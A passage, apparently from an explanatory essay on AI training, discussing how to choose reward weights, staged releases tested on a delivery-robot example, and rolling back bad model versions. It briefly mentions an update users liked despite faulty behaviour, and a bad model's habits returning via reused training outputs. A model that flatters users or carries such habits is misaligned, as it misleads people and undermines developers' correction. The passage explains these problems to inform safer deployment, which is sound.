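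The participants had an easier job than real designers because they saw the ideal path and only had to find weights that reproduced it. For a chatbot, someone would first have to decide what a good answer looks like. Developers could still try choosing weights separately for medical questions, programming and condolence messages, then inferring a common set, though this extrapolates from grids and a robot arm. They would need a training run for each set of weights, whereas a robot can quickly compute its best path for any weights. They could approximate those runs by ranking a fixed collection of sampled answers under each set, but would miss any behaviour that appears only during training.

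### Staged release and rollback

Developers can also find unfamiliar situations by releasing a model to a few users first. This replaces some of the guesswork about what users will do, and it works best for failures that are common and easy to notice. Suppose the delivery robot with a weight of 4 goes first to ten of the 300 buildings, chosen at random. It fails in 16 of the 300, so there is a 57% chance that the ten include none of those 16. With 50 buildings, the chance falls to about 5%. It could stay much higher if the first customers all have similar buildings.

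A staged release can't replace stated requirements, because someone has to recognise a failure when it occurs, and users may like the faulty behaviour, as in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update. If a failure would be unacceptable even once, developers have to look for it in simulation or under close supervision rather than through a staged release.

Marples and Magill's manager rolls back before the telephones receive any message. Rolling back to an earlier model limits how long a bad version stays in use, but by then users have already read its answers and agents have already acted. The company may also have used some of the bad version's outputs as training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins, so the habit can return in a later model.

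Restoring the earlier model also removes every improvement made since then, and it doesn't identify which reward terms conflicted. If the developers train a new version on the same combination of terms, they may get the same behaviour.
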